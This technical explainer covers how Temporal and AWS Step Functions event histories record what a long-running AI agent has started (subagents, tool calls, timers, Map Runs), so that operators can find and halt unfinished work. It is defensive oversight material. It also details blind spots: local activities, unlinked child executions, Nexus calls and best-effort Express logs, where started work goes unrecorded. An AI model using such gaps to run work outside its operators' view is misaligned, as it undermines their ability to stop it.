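# Event histories in durable workflow engines as records of what an AI agent has started

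## What an agent starts, and what a workflow engine writes down

A durable workflow engine is a service that records a program's progress outside the program's own process, so that the program can resume after a failure. Businesses use these engines for jobs like bank transfers and expense reports, and developers now run AI agents on them too. The engine's record also lists what an agent has started, which matters to anyone who has to stop the agent.

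Suppose an operator wants to stop an agent that has been working for two days. The agent has three subagents, each making tool calls. One of those calls is running a test suite on a rented machine, and a delayed job will send an email tomorrow morning. Killing the agent's process won't stop the work on other machines, and the email job has no process to kill because it hasn't started. The operator needs a list of unfinished work before stopping any of it.

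Agents of this kind are ordinary products. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes hosted agents that run for days, divide a task among parallel subagents and send their tool calls to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that may belong to OpenAI, the customer or a third company. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for the company's own research machines, which tracks every research workload in which a model generates output and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Halting the output prevents the model from ordering further work, but a test suite already running on another machine can continue without it.

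### What a crash loses

A running program keeps track in memory of the line it has reached, the values of its variables and the answers it is waiting for. All of this is lost when the process dies. The loss hardly matters for a program that takes two seconds, since someone can run it again. In *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, Kiran Prakash (2026) gives the example of an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for the goods. If the agent crashes in the second week and starts again from the beginning, it may well order the parts twice.

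Programmers can guard against this by hand, with tables of saved state, a job that reconciles them and retry logic around every outside call. In durable execution, the engine does this work. As Prakash defines it, the runtime records the result of each step that interacts with the outside world. After a failure, the program runs again, skips the steps it had completed and rebuilds its state from the record.

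Workflow engines keep this record using a method called event sourcing. *Event Sourcing*, a page in the manual for Workflow DevKit, a toolkit for durable programs, defines it as storing state changes as a sequence of events instead of updating records. Similarly, a bank statement lists the transactions that produce the balance. An ordinary database row might hold an agent's current status, such as "waiting", but each update overwrites the previous one.

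*ESAA* (2026) applies the pattern to coding agents. Its log of intentions, decisions and effects is the source of truth, and software derives the repository's current state from it. Replaying the log reproduced that state in both trials, though the trials were small. One had 9 tasks and 49 events, and the other had 50 tasks and 86 events, with four agents working concurrently.

### The units of a workflow

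A workflow execution is one run of a workflow, with its own identifier and event history. The event history is an ordered list of events to which the engine only appends. An activity is a unit of work with outside effects, such as a model call or a tool call. A timer is a wait that the engine stores and ends by itself, even if no process is running in the meantime. A child workflow is a workflow execution that another execution started, with a recorded link between the two. It suits a subagent, which then has its own event history.

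Workflow and activity code runs in a process called a worker, which the engine's user operates. Temporal, the company behind the open-source engine of the same name, calls it a common misconception that its service runs the customer's code. The service schedules work and records what happened, while workers on the customer's machines poll a queue for tasks. Switching off all the workers therefore interrupts an agent without ending it. The engine still holds the tasks and will hand them out as soon as a worker starts polling again, perhaps after an automatic restart that nobody anticipated.

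### A record growing line by line

An agent might be asked to find out why a shop's checkout page is slow. Its workflow code requests a plan from a model, starts a subagent to read the server logs, restarts a test server and waits ten minutes. Then it collects the subagent's report and calls the model again.

The workflow code carries out none of this directly. When it reaches a call such as "run this activity", a library in the worker turns the call into a command, which is a request to the engine. The worker sends its commands once the code can go no further without an answer. The engine then schedules the work and appends an event. In simplified form the history grows like this:

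| Line | Entry the engine appends | Outstanding afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workflow execution started, with the question as input | Nothing |
| 2 | Activity scheduled: ask the model for a plan | Model call |
| 3 | Activity completed, with the plan as its result | Nothing |
| 4 | Child workflow started: read the server logs | Subagent |
| 5 | Activity scheduled: restart the test server | Subagent, restart |
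| 6 | Activity completed: server restarted | Subagent |
| 7 | Timer started: ten minutes | Subagent, timer |
| 8 | Timer fired | Subagent |
| 9 | Child workflow completed, with the subagent's report | Nothing |
| 10 | Activity scheduled: ask the model what to do next | Model call |

Anyone can work out the right-hand column, which is not part of the history, by pairing each start with its end. An outstanding subtask is a child workflow, activity or timer whose start is in the history but whose end is not. An operator who checks just after line 7 finds two. The subagent's tool calls are in its own history, so the operator has to follow the link from line 4 to see them.

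Much of what the code does leaves no entry in the event history. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* follows a program that takes a pizza order, and only four of its statements produce commands: two activities, a timer and the final return. The worker adds up the prices and checks whether the customer lives too far away without involving the engine.

### Replay

Suppose the worker's machine fails just after line 7. The engine runs the timer, so it still fires on time, and the engine appends line 8. Another worker fetches the history and runs the workflow code from its first statement, with the input from line 1. When the code reaches the model call, the library finds lines 2 and 3 and returns the recorded plan without sending a command. It handles the subagent, the restart and the timer the same way. After that, no recorded events are left to match, and the library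 sends new commands as the code continues. This process, called replay, rebuilds a workflow's state by running its code again against the recorded results.

Replay works only if the code issues the same commands in the same order each time, which programmers call determinism. Temporal gives the example of a program that draws a random number and sleeps for four hours if the number is 50 or more. The first run draws 84 and starts a timer. The replay draws 14, skips the timer and issues a command for an activity where the history has a timer, so it cannot continue.

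Language models are about as unpredictable as a random number generator, since the same question can produce two different plans. Putting the model call in an activity solves this, because the engine records the answer once and reads it back during replay. Temporal requires workflow code to be deterministic but allows applications to contain unpredictable operations, especially calls to language models. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reverses this requirement when it states that durable engines forbid non-deterministic activity bodies.

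Engines' documentation differs on what happens after a mismatch. According to Mistral AI's *Events*, the workflow fails. Temporal by default retries the stuck piece of workflow code until someone repairs it, and the execution stays open. Temporal's only open status is "Running", which covers waiting as well as progress, so an operator who sees it can infer little more than that the execution has not closed. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) explains that an edit to the program also causes this kind of failure if it alters the sequence of commands under a running execution, unless the programmer marks the new version.

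Replay skips only completed steps. If the worker dies after restarting the test server but before reporting back, the history has line 5 without line 6, and the engine cannot determine whether the restart took place. Temporal schedules the activity again. Cloudflare (2026) documents the same behaviour in an experimental version of the loop that drives OpenAI's Codex agent. That version reuses the recorded results of completed model and tool calls and can run interrupted ones again.

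Some actions, such as charging a customer, do harm when repeated, while others, such as restarting a server, do not. A common precaution is an idempotency key, an identifier on each request that lets the receiver recognise a repeat. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* cites a measurement from an earlier work, LIMBO, in which such keys cut the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%.

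### In what sense the record is authoritative

An event history is authoritative in the narrow sense that it determines what the workflow engine dispatches. The engine hands out an activity, sets a timer or starts a child workflow only on the basis of what it has recorded, so the history is complete for work that the engine starts. Mistral AI calls the history the source of truth for a workflow's state. Temporal describes its own as a complete record of everything that happened in a workflow execution, which is too broad if taken literally.

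The event history doesn't record what code does by itself. It marks an activity as completed when a worker reports completion to the engine. If the tool that restarts the test server also launches a background script there, line 6 marks the activity as completed while the script is still running, and no later entry records the script.

A single history may also leave out some of what an agent has started. The subagent's steps are in a separate history, and Temporal lets a program start an activity directly, without a workflow. The engine keeps track of that activity, but it would not appear in the agent's own history.

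Many teams already use traces, a different record of what their agents do. A trace is a set of spans that share an identifier, and each span is a timed record of one operation, sent by the program itself. Some spans never arrive, but the program continues regardless. A program can also send spans about work that no engine dispatched, such as the background script, if its programmer included the code to do so. A system can keep both records. Mistral AI's *What is Mistral Workflows?* lists a searchable event history and traces in OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard.

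### From Amazon's workflow service to AI agents

The design is older than today's agents. Temporal's *Who we are* dates its beginnings to 2009, when Maxim Fateev was technical lead for the first public version of Amazon's Simple Workflow Service and worked on it with Samar Abbas. Abbas then went to Microsoft and in 2014 created the Durable Task Framework, which Microsoft later adopted for its Azure Durable Functions, as Fateev told the podcast SE Radio. In 2015 the two met again at Uber and built Cadence. They later created Temporal by forking Cadence, which means they copied its code and developed the copy separately.

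Workflow engines differ in how they keep state. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) contrasts Temporal, which replays ordinary code, with DBOS, which holds workflow state in a database, and AWS Step Functions, which works from a written description of the steps.

It is harder to tell how widely agents use these engines, because most of the evidence comes from companies with a product to sell. Software Engineering Daily's *Temporal and Durable Execution for AI Agents* (2026) calls Temporal foundational infrastructure for AI and agent workloads, in the notes to an interview with Fateev. Temporal's February 2026 funding announcement quoted an OpenAI vice president, Venkat Venkataramani, who called durable execution "a core requirement for modern AI systems" and said that Temporal plays a role in how OpenAI thinks about reliable execution. Neither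 remark establishes that OpenAI's agents run on Temporal. Temporal did work with OpenAI's engineers to build a working demonstration of sandbox agents running as durable workflows, which is in OpenAI's official code repository.

*Workflows for work that runs the business* (2026), from the French model developer Mistral AI, introduces a product built on Temporal's engine and names ASML, France Travail and La Banque Postale among the organisations already running it. One customer's workflow checks the papers for a cargo shipment, waits as long as necessary for a person to approve anything doubtful, and then releases the cargo. Mistral hosts the Temporal service, which stores the event history, while the customer runs the workers that execute the code.

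## How Temporal records child workflows, activities and timers

Temporal's server guarantees that the event for each subtask is stored before any worker can receive that subtask, so a running agent's history includes all the work it has dispatched. The history gives less information about how far each subtask has progressed. The record of an agent that runs for weeks may also be split across many histories, which the reader has to join.

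### From a command to a running task

Suppose the agent investigating a slow checkout page is about to restart a test server. Its workflow code runs in a workflow task, which lasts until the code has to wait for something. The worker then sends Temporal a command called ScheduleActivityTask.

Temporal explains that two of its services handle the command. The History Service keeps the event histories, and the Matching Service manages the queues that workers poll. The History Service first creates an ActivityTaskScheduled event in memory. It also creates a transfer task, an internal instruction to put the restart on a queue. Finally, it updates a summary of the execution called mutable state, which lists the activities, timers and child workflows in progress. The service keeps this list because working it out from the events each time would be slow.

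The History Service then writes to the database in this order:

1. It appends the new event to the history.
2. In a single transaction, which the database carries out completely or not at all, it saves the updated mutable state and the transfer task.

A background process reads the transfer task only after this, and then asks the Matching Service to queue the restart. A worker polling the queue receives the task and runs it.

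According to Temporal's *History Service*, mutable state includes the identity of the latest event it reflects, and an event is valid only if mutable state reflects it. If the History Service crashes after the first of the two writes, the database holds an event that mutable state doesn't reflect, so the event is invalid. There is no transfer task either, so no worker can receive the restart until a worker submits the command again. If the service crashes after the second write, the database holds both the valid event and the transfer task, and the process that takes over will dispatch the restart. It might process the transfer task twice, because the service saves its position in the queue only periodically.

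A worker can't receive an activity before the history holds a valid event for it. Workers get a workflow's activities only from the Matching Service, which gets them only through transfer tasks. A transfer task exists only if the second write succeeded, and that write also made the event valid. Programmers call this arrangement a transactional outbox, because the outgoing message waits in the same database as the state it belongs to.

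An activity recorded in the history has not necessarily started. It may wait in its queue for hours if no worker is polling, and it may never begin. For someone trying to stop an agent, an entry for work that never began is a much safer error than a missing entry.

Temporal records child workflows and timers with the same two writes. For a child workflow, it stores a transfer task that starts the new execution. For a timer, it stores a task with a trigger time. At that time, the History Service appends TimerFired and schedules another workflow task.

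Temporal assigns each execution to a history shard, a fixed partition that holds the execution's history, its mutable state and the internal queues. Because the mutable state and pending tasks are in the same shard, one transaction can cover both. Only one server process owns a shard at a time. A number that increases over time lets the database reject late writes from a former owner.

### A formal version of the argument

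Microsoft's Durable Functions, which shares some of Temporal's ancestry, works similarly. *Durable Functions* (Burckhardt, Gillum and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical model of the system and proves that crashes don't disturb its internal state.

In their model, reliable storage keeps a queue of messages and a current state for each workflow and activity. A worker takes the waiting messages, *g_in*, and the state, *x_pre*. It runs the code until the code finishes or has to wait. This produces a new state, *x_post*, and some outgoing messages, *g_out*, such as a request to start an activity. The worker then submits everything in one commit. Leaving out some identifiers, the rule for accepting it is:

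```
(g_new g_in, x_pre) + commit(g_in, x_pre, x_post, g_out)
    ⇒ (g_new, x_post), with g_out added to the right queues
```

*g_new* stands for messages that arrived while the worker was busy and remain in the queue. Storage accepts the commit only if *g_in* and *x_pre* still match the stored values. If two workers run the same piece of work, the first commit changes those values, so the second fails. Outgoing messages are sent only as part of an accepted commit, so an activity can't start unless storage has also saved the state that records it.

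Burckhardt and colleagues prove that every execution of this crash-prone model corresponds to an execution of an ideal one in which nothing fails and everything happens exactly once. They then replace the stored state with a history of incoming and outgoing messages, and the two versions are equivalent provided the workflow code is deterministic. In the history version, a single commit includes both the outgoing message and its record. Temporal gets the same effect with two writes and the rule about valid events, but its own account gives a prose argument for this, not a proof.

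The theorem doesn't cover calls to outside services. A system can't reliably distinguish a dead worker from a slow one, so it may give the same activity to a second worker while the first is still running. Storage accepts only one result, but an outside service could receive both calls. Burckhardt and colleagues left external calls out of the crash-prone model for this reason. A single unfinished activity in the history may therefore correspond to two running copies of a tool call.

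### Opening and closing events

Temporal numbers every event in a workflow's history. The event that records the end of a child workflow, activity or timer includes the number of the event that recorded its start, so a program can match the two.

| Unit | Opening event | Events that end it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | ActivityTaskScheduled | ActivityTaskCompleted, ActivityTaskFailed, ActivityTaskTimedOut, ActivityTaskCanceled |
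| Timer | TimerStarted | TimerFired, TimerCanceled |
| Child workflow | StartChildWorkflowExecutionInitiated | StartChildWorkflowExecutionFailed, if the child never started; otherwise ChildWorkflowExecutionCompleted, -Failed, -Canceled, -TimedOut or -Terminated |

Some event names could mislead a program that matches on words. ActivityTaskCancelRequested records only that the workflow asked to cancel an activity, and doesn't end the activity. StartChildWorkflowExecutionFailed records that a child failed to start, usually because another execution already has the requested identifier, rather than that it failed while running.

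### Fifteen events from one agent

Suppose the checkout agent gets its plan from the model and then makes three requests at once: a subagent to read the logs, a restart of the test server and a ten-minute wait. Its history might look like this:

| No. | Event | What it records | Refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WorkflowExecutionStarted | The question; no parent, because a person started the agent | |
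| 2 | WorkflowTaskScheduled | The workflow code is ready to run | |
| 3 | WorkflowTaskStarted | A worker has picked up the workflow task | 2 |
| 4 | WorkflowTaskCompleted | The worker has sent one command | 2, 3 |
| 5 | ActivityTaskScheduled | Ask the model for a plan | 4 |
| 6 | ActivityTaskStarted | Attempt 2, with the error from attempt 1 | 5 |
| 7 | ActivityTaskCompleted | The plan | 5, 6 |
| 8 | WorkflowTaskScheduled | The code can continue | |
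| 9 | WorkflowTaskStarted | A worker has picked up the workflow task | 8 |
| 10 | WorkflowTaskCompleted | The worker has sent three commands | 8, 9 |
| 11 | StartChildWorkflowExecutionInitiated | Start a subagent with the workflow ID "read-logs" | 10 |
| 12 | ActivityTaskScheduled | Restart the test server | 10 |
| 13 | TimerStarted | Wait ten minutes | 10 |
| 14 | ChildWorkflowExecutionStarted | The subagent has started, with its run ID | 11 |
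| 15 | WorkflowTaskScheduled | The code can continue | |

Seven of the fifteen events concern workflow tasks, and an operator looking for subtasks can skip them. Of the rest, events 11, 12 and 13 have no closing event, so the subagent, the restart and the timer are outstanding.

The agent's history and the subagent's history each identify the other workflow. In the agent's history, event 11 contains the subagent's workflow ID, a name that the program can choose. Event 14 adds the subagent's run ID, which identifies one run under that name. The first event in the subagent's history contains the agent's workflow ID and run ID, and the number of the event that recorded the request, 11. An operator who finds an unfamiliar subagent can therefore trace it to the request that started it. Event 11 also identifies the workflow task that sent the request, here event 10.

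Only child workflows have the parent fields. If code inside an activity uses an ordinary Temporal client to start another workflow, the new execution has a history, but that history doesn't record a parent.

### What the history delays or leaves out

The table doesn't show whether a worker has begun restarting the test server, because Temporal doesn't write ActivityTaskStarted to the history until the activity closes. If a worker picked up the restart a minute ago, the event will appear only when the restart ends, numbered 16 or higher. Until then, a running activity looks the same as one still waiting in a queue. The difference matters to an operator because queued work has had no outside effects yet.

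Temporal also adds no event to the history when an attempt fails and the retry policy allows another. It sends the activity back to the Matching Service, so a tool call on its twentieth attempt has the same single ActivityTaskScheduled event as one on its first. The number of the last attempt appears when the activity closes, as in event 6. The guarantee that the server records an activity before dispatching it therefore doesn't extend to each attempt. If the server retried because of a timeout, the first attempt may still be running when the second begins.

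Temporal's introductory walkthrough simplifies when the server records ActivityTaskStarted and how it records retries. In the walkthrough, the server appends ActivityTaskStarted as soon as a worker picks up the activity, and a retry adds a new ActivityTaskScheduled. A reader who relied on this might wrongly conclude from a missing ActivityTaskStarted that nothing was running.

Local activities leave a larger gap in the history. A local activity runs inside the worker as part of a workflow task, so Temporal's server never dispatches it. The worker reports the result in a MarkerRecorded event, which Temporal places after the WorkflowTaskCompleted event of the same workflow task. A local activity that is still running therefore has no event of its own. The operator sees only a workflow task that has started and not completed, which looks the same as slow workflow code. Even a finished local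 activity can be missing from the history if the worker hasn't yet reported back on the workflow task. Developers like local activities because they avoid a trip through the server, but a tool call that someone may need to stop shouldn't run as a local activity.

The history also ends when the execution closes. Its last event records completion, failure, timeout, cancellation, termination or Continue-As-New. If the checkout agent finished just after event 15, its history would always show the subagent as outstanding, even after the subagent had stopped running. When a closed parent's history shows a child as outstanding, the operator has to check the child's own history to learn its status.

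### Limits on size and on pending work

Temporal's *System limits* lists a maximum history size of 51,200 events or 50 MB, with a warning at 10,240 events or 10 MB. In the example, the model call and the workflow task that followed it used six events, numbers 5 to 10. At that rate, an agent could make about 8,500 calls one after another before reaching the event limit.

Agents will often reach the size cap first. The history stores the input and result of every activity, and an agent typically sends the model the whole conversation with each call. If each call carried 100 KB of conversation, the inputs alone would reach the 50 MB cap after about 500 calls. Temporal recommends keeping large data in external storage. It also limits a single request to 2 MB and the events from one transaction to 4 MB.

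When an execution exceeds the limit on events, Temporal terminates it by default on servers that customers run themselves. Termination closes a workflow without running its code again, so an agent that hits the limit can't cancel its own subtasks. Customers can raise the limit on their own servers but not on Temporal's cloud service.

Temporal separately caps work in progress at 2,000 unfinished activities and 2,000 unfinished child workflows per execution, and recommends staying at or below 500. Temporal's *Workflow Execution limits* explains that each item in progress takes up an entry in mutable state, and too many entries make storage unstable. If the agent tries to start a child workflow beyond the cap, the workflow task fails and Temporal retries it. The extra child doesn't start, so hitting the cap never produces an unrecorded subtask. Because the caps apply to each execution separately,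 a tree of agents can exceed them. For example, an agent with 500 subagents, each running 500 activities, has 250,000 activities in progress across 501 histories.

### Joining the runs of one agent

A long-running agent stays under the size limit by using Continue-As-New, which closes the current run and starts another with the same workflow ID. Temporal does both in one transaction, so neither happens without the other. The new run has a different run ID and, as Temporal's *Continue-As-New* explains, begins its own event history. Temporal suggests when to do this through a field in the WorkflowTaskStarted event, which also records the history's current size.

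Several identifiers connect the resulting histories:

| Field | Where it appears | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| `parent_workflow_execution` | First event of a child | The run that started the child |
| `root_workflow_execution` | First event of any descendant | The run at the top of the tree |
| `continued_execution_run_id` | First event after Continue-As-New or a retry | The previous run |
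| `first_execution_run_id` | First event of every run | The first run in the chain |
| `base_run_id` | WorkflowTaskFailed event that a reset adds | The run before the reset |

Suppose the checkout agent starts a subagent on Monday, then continues as a new run on Tuesday and starts a second subagent. According to Temporal's *Child Workflows*, children don't carry over to the parent's new run. Tuesday's history therefore doesn't include Monday's subagent, and an operator who opens only the latest run would miss it. Monday's subagent may still be running, depending on a setting called the parent close policy.

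The root field doesn't solve this, because each run of a top-level workflow that continues as new is its own root, according to Temporal's *Class*, the reference for the fields in a history's first event. Monday's subagent has Monday's run as its root, and the second subagent has Tuesday's. To find both, the operator has to follow the chain of runs back from Tuesday's, as far as the server still retains the histories, and check each history for children with no recorded end. Searching by workflow ID is quicker, but a later, unrelated execution may reuse the ID. Using the first run's ID avoids that confusion.

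When the subagent is the one that continues as new, its new runs keep the original root, so the operator can still trace them back to it. The parent's history, however, gets no new event. Temporal's *Child Workflow calling Continue As New* shows that the parent is notified only when the child finally completes, fails or times out. The run ID in the parent's history may therefore belong to a run that closed days ago. That run's last event contains the next run's ID, so the operator can follow the runs forward from there.

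Retrying a whole workflow works much like Continue-As-New. The failed or timed-out run contains the next run's ID, and the next run contains the previous run's ID, the attempt number and the earlier failure. Activity retries don't create these links because they stay within the same run.

### Resets

A reset takes an execution back to an earlier point in its history and continues from there as a new run, for example after an operator has fixed a bug. The new run's history branches off at that point, so it doesn't list subtasks that the old run started afterward. Those subtasks are still in the old run's history, which the operator can find through `base_run_id`.

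Nakajima (2026) explains in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* that the old run still matters because copying the first part of its log can't undo an email or a charge in the part left behind. Nakajima examined 317,296 possible cutting points in 5,540 public logs of agent runtimes. At 36,251 of them, the cut fell in the middle of a model request, and the run couldn't safely continue. Another 120,969 were safe only if the runtime reused a recorded answer instead of calling the model again. None of the 121 actual forks in the logs involved an outside effect, so they don't test the case that would worry an operator most.

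Temporal's documentation is inconsistent about whether a reset changes the first run's ID. It describes a reset as part of the chain which that ID identifies, but then states that a reset changes the ID. The reference for the first event supports the first description, and also lists a field, `original_execution_run_id`, that a reset leaves unchanged. Software that traces agents through resets should check both fields on the server version in use.

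Sources also conflict on whether a reset child workflow keeps its link to its parent. In the Temporal forum thread *Propagation of child workflow state to parent after a rerun (reset)*, sstro asked why a parent remained failed after a reset had allowed its child to succeed. The answer was that the reset creates an execution with no link to the parent. According to the current reference, however, a reset child keeps its original root, which only an execution with a parent can have. The parent stays failed in either case, because a closed execution never reopens.

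### Nexus operations

Nexus lets a workflow call an operation in another namespace, which is a separate area of a Temporal installation with its own executions. An agent might use it to order a database copy from another team. Temporal adds a NexusOperationScheduled event to the caller's history when the agent makes the request and, for operations that take a while, a NexusOperationStarted event once the other side has accepted it. A final event records whether the operation completed, failed, timed out or was cancelled. An execution can have up to 30 of these operations in progress, compared with 2,000 child workflows, and each operation can last up to 60 days.

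A workflow started through a Nexus operation isn't a child of the workflow that called it, so its parent fields don't lead back to the agent. Temporal events have a `links` field that can identify the Nexus operation that started an execution. A program that traces executions through parent fields alone will miss the work the agent started through Nexus.

Several callers can also attach to the same workflow on the other side. If two agents are waiting for the same database copy, an operator who stops it because of the first agent also stops it for the second. The operation may also run outside Temporal, in which case the agent's history contains the request and, for a longer operation, a token for cancelling it, but there is no second event history to read.

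## How AWS Step Functions records steps and nested executions

AWS Step Functions, Amazon's cloud workflow service, also keeps a numbered event history for each execution. Its links between executions are weaker than Temporal's. A parent's history can show the task that started a subagent as finished while the subagent is still working, and the subagent's history identifies its parent only if the developer set that up.

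Developers describe the work as a state machine, a set of steps called states and the rules for moving between them. Step Functions runs this description directly, so there is no workflow code to replay or keep deterministic. A Task state does work outside the state machine, such as calling a model, a Wait state pauses, and a Parallel state runs several branches at once.

### A short history

A program reads an execution's history by calling GetExecutionHistory. AWS's *GetExecutionHistory* includes this output from a state machine whose only state produces a greeting:

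| `id` | `previousEventId` | `type` | Seconds since start | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ExecutionStarted | 0 | Empty input; the role that sets the execution's permissions |
| 2 | 0 | PassStateEntered | 0.032 | The state's name and input |
| 3 | 2 | PassStateExited | 0.032 | The state's name and output, "Hello World!" |
| 4 | 3 | ExecutionSucceeded | 0.032 | The same output |

Step Functions numbers events sequentially from one. AWS's *HistoryEvent* defines `previousEventId` as the ID of the previous event, but this isn't always the preceding number, since event 2 has a `previousEventId` of 0 here. The field is most useful when an execution has parallel branches, because their events are mixed together in the history and `previousEventId` points to the preceding event in the same branch.

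Suppose a developer builds the checkout agent as a state machine. One Task state gets a plan from the model, and a Parallel state then starts the log-reading subagent and a ten-minute wait. The history might look like this:

| `id` | `previousEventId` | `type` | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ExecutionStarted | The question |
| 2 | 0 | TaskStateEntered | "Ask the model" |
| 3 | 2 | TaskScheduled | The request to the model |
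| 4 | 3 | TaskStarted | The call has begun |
| 5 | 4 | TaskSucceeded | The plan |
| 6 | 5 | TaskStateExited | "Ask the model" |
| 7 | 6 | ParallelStateEntered | "Investigate" |
| 8 | 7 | ParallelStateStarted | The branches can begin |
| 9 | 8 | TaskStateEntered | "Read the logs" |
| 10 | 8 | WaitStateEntered | "Ten minutes" |
| 11 | 9 | TaskScheduled | The request to start the subagent |
| 12 | 11 | TaskStarted | The call has begun |
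| 13 | 12 | TaskSubmitted | The reply, with the subagent's identifier |

Events 9 and 10 both point to event 8 because each begins a branch. To find unfinished states, an operator looks for Entered events without matching Exited events. In this history, the unfinished states are the Parallel state and the two states inside it. The WaitStateEntered event includes the state's name and input but not the length of the wait, which the operator must look up in the state machine's definition.

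According to AWS's *Redriving Map Runs in Step Functions executions*, Step Functions applies the same test when someone redrives a failed execution, which means restarting it from the states that didn't finish. A closed execution can therefore resume, unlike one in Temporal. It can be redriven for up to 14 days after it ends, according to AWS's *Step Functions service quotas*.

### Three ways to start a subagent

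A Task state can start another execution by calling StartExecution. The developer chooses among three patterns by changing the ending of one field in the state's definition:

| Ending | When the parent continues | What TaskSucceeded in the parent's history shows |
|---|---|---|
| `startExecution` | When StartExecution replies | The child started |
| `startExecution.sync` | When the child closes | The child succeeded |
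| `startExecution.waitForTaskToken` | When a program returns a token | A program reported success with the token |

With all three, the parent's TaskScheduled event stores the parameters of the call, including the child's input. The parent's history also stores the reply from StartExecution. LocalStack's *Step Functions*, the manual for an emulator of the service, shows a reply containing the start time and the child's Amazon Resource Name (ARN), AWS's standard identifier. If the parent waits for the child, the reply is in the TaskSubmitted event. AWS's *TaskSubmittedEventDetails* defines that event's output as the response when a task has started. If the parent doesn't wait, the reply is the task's result and is in the TaskSucceeded event.

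If a parent doesn't wait for its subagent, the parent's history shows a successful task and an exited state while the subagent may have hours of work left. No later event in that history records the subagent's end, so an operator who looks for running work by matching start events to end events would miss it. The operator has to collect the child's ARN from every StartExecution task, finished or not, and check each child separately.

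Calls to other services have the same problem. For Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for hosting AI agents, AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions* lists only one supported pattern, in which the workflow continues after the first reply.

With `.sync`, the parent's task stays open until the child closes. (A variant, `.sync:2`, returns the child's output as structured data instead of text.) According to AWS, Step Functions detects the child's end through events and by polling. If the parent's role lacks the necessary permissions, detection may be delayed, and until it happens the parent's history shows a finished subagent as outstanding. The history can also show a job as finished while it is still running. A developer can give a `.sync` job a task token, and if the job returns the token early, Step Functions closes the task and stops monitoring the job, which may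 still be running.

A task token is a random string that Step Functions generates for a waiting task. In the `waitForTaskToken` pattern, the developer puts the token in the child execution's input, and the parent execution waits until a program in the same AWS account returns the token and reports success or failure. The child could return the token partway through its work and continue. It could also finish without returning the token, which would leave the parent waiting for up to a year unless the developer had set a timeout or required heartbeats.

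### How a child identifies its parent

None of these patterns makes a nested execution record its parent automatically. The ExecutionStarted event has fields for the input, the role and the version of the state machine, but none for the execution that made the request. AWS's *Start workflow executions from a task state in Step Functions* recommends adding the parent's ID to the child's input under a special name:

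```
"AWS_STEP_FUNCTIONS_STARTED_BY_EXECUTION_ID.$": "$$.Execution.Id"
```

The expression on the right reads the ID from the context object, which contains information about the current execution that Step Functions provides to each state. If the value is present, the Step Functions console links the two executions.

Developers can easily leave out the parent execution's ID. AWS's Cloud Development Kit, a library for setting up cloud services from program code, has an option called `associateWithParent` that adds the ID, but AWS's *class StepFunctionsStartExecution (construct)* lists its default as false. The ID is also ordinary input, so a program that starts an execution could supply the wrong one, whereas Temporal's server fills in the parent fields itself. Step Functions also has no equivalent of Temporal's root field, so an operator tracing a deeply nested subagent has to go up one level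 at a time.

GetExecutionHistory has an option, `includeExecutionData`, to leave out inputs and outputs. A monitoring program that leaves them out to save bandwidth won't get the parent's ID from the child's history or the child's ARN from the parent's.

### Distributed Map

An agent may need to repeat the same steps for thousands of items, such as a year's log files. A Map state does this in one of two modes. In Inline mode, Step Functions records the iterations in the parent execution's history, and about 40 can run at once. In Distributed mode, each iteration is a child execution with a separate history. Up to 10,000 child executions can run at once, according to AWS's *Using Map state in Distributed mode for large-scale parallel workloads*.

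For a Distributed Map, the parent's history has a MapRunStarted event containing the ARN of the Map Run that groups the children, rather than a list of individual children. The operator can get that list by passing the ARN to the ListExecutions call. AWS's *Viewing a Distributed Map Run execution in Step Functions* asks for the parent workflow's ARN instead, which appears to be a slip, since the parameter is named `mapRunArn`. The list omits completed children after 90 days, even if the parent is still running.

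A Map Run's child executions can be traced to their origin more reliably than other nested executions. According to AWS, the details that Step Functions returns for each child include the Map Run's ARN. AWS's *DescribeMapRun* shows that a Map Run's own details include the ARN of the execution that started it, along with counts of pending, running and finished children. An operator can therefore trace an unfamiliar child to the agent in two steps, without relying on the developer to have passed a value.

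A MapRunStarted event doesn't prove that any child execution has started. An account can have up to 1,000 open Map Runs, and any more wait at that event until others finish. One Map state can also have several Map Runs, because Step Functions creates a new one each time it retries the state. AWS's *ListMapRuns* documents a call that returns all the Map Runs for an execution.

The counts of failed items are a poor guide to outside effects. If a child execution processes a batch of 1,000 items and one fails, Step Functions counts all 1,000 as failed, even though the child may already have sent emails for the other 999.

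Reading the histories of 10,000 children takes about eight minutes at one call each, because the default quotas allow a burst of 400 GetExecutionHistory calls and then 20 a second. Each call returns at most 1,000 events, so longer histories need more calls.

### Standard and Express workflows

A developer has to make each state machine either Standard or Express and can't change the type later. Everything above about GetExecutionHistory applies only to Standard workflows. Express workflows are for large numbers of short jobs, and AWS's *Best practices for Step Functions* suggests nesting them inside Standard workflows to reduce costs. AWS's *Choosing workflow type in Step Functions* sets out the main differences:

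| | Standard | Express |
|---|---|---|
| Longest execution | One year | Five minutes |
| How often an execution runs | Exactly once | At least once if the caller doesn't wait for the result; at most once if it does |
| Where the history is | Step Functions, for 90 days after the execution closes | CloudWatch Logs, if logging is on |
| Support for `.sync` and task tokens | Yes | No |

Step Functions sends these entries to CloudWatch Logs, AWS's general log storage service, on a best-effort basis. AWS's *Using CloudWatch Logs to log execution history in Step Functions* warns that the logs aren't guaranteed to be complete or timely. An operator therefore can't conclude from a missing entry that an Express subagent never started something. Developers who need a guaranteed history can use a Standard workflow or have the Express workflow write its own records to a database.

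Logging is on by default for Express workflows created in the console, but not for those created through the API. Even with logging on, a log at the ERROR level includes failures and timeouts but omits the events for starting executions and scheduling tasks, so it can't provide a list of running work.

The five-minute limit makes these gaps less serious. Even without a log, an operator knows that a single run of an Express subagent can't last more than five minutes, although a job it started elsewhere might run longer.

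AWS guarantees the history of a Standard workflow. However, Step Functions is closed source, so outsiders can't check whether it always saves an event before calling another service, as they can with Temporal's open-source server. The evidence that the history includes all dispatched work is therefore weaker for Step Functions than for Temporal.

### The limit of 25,000 events

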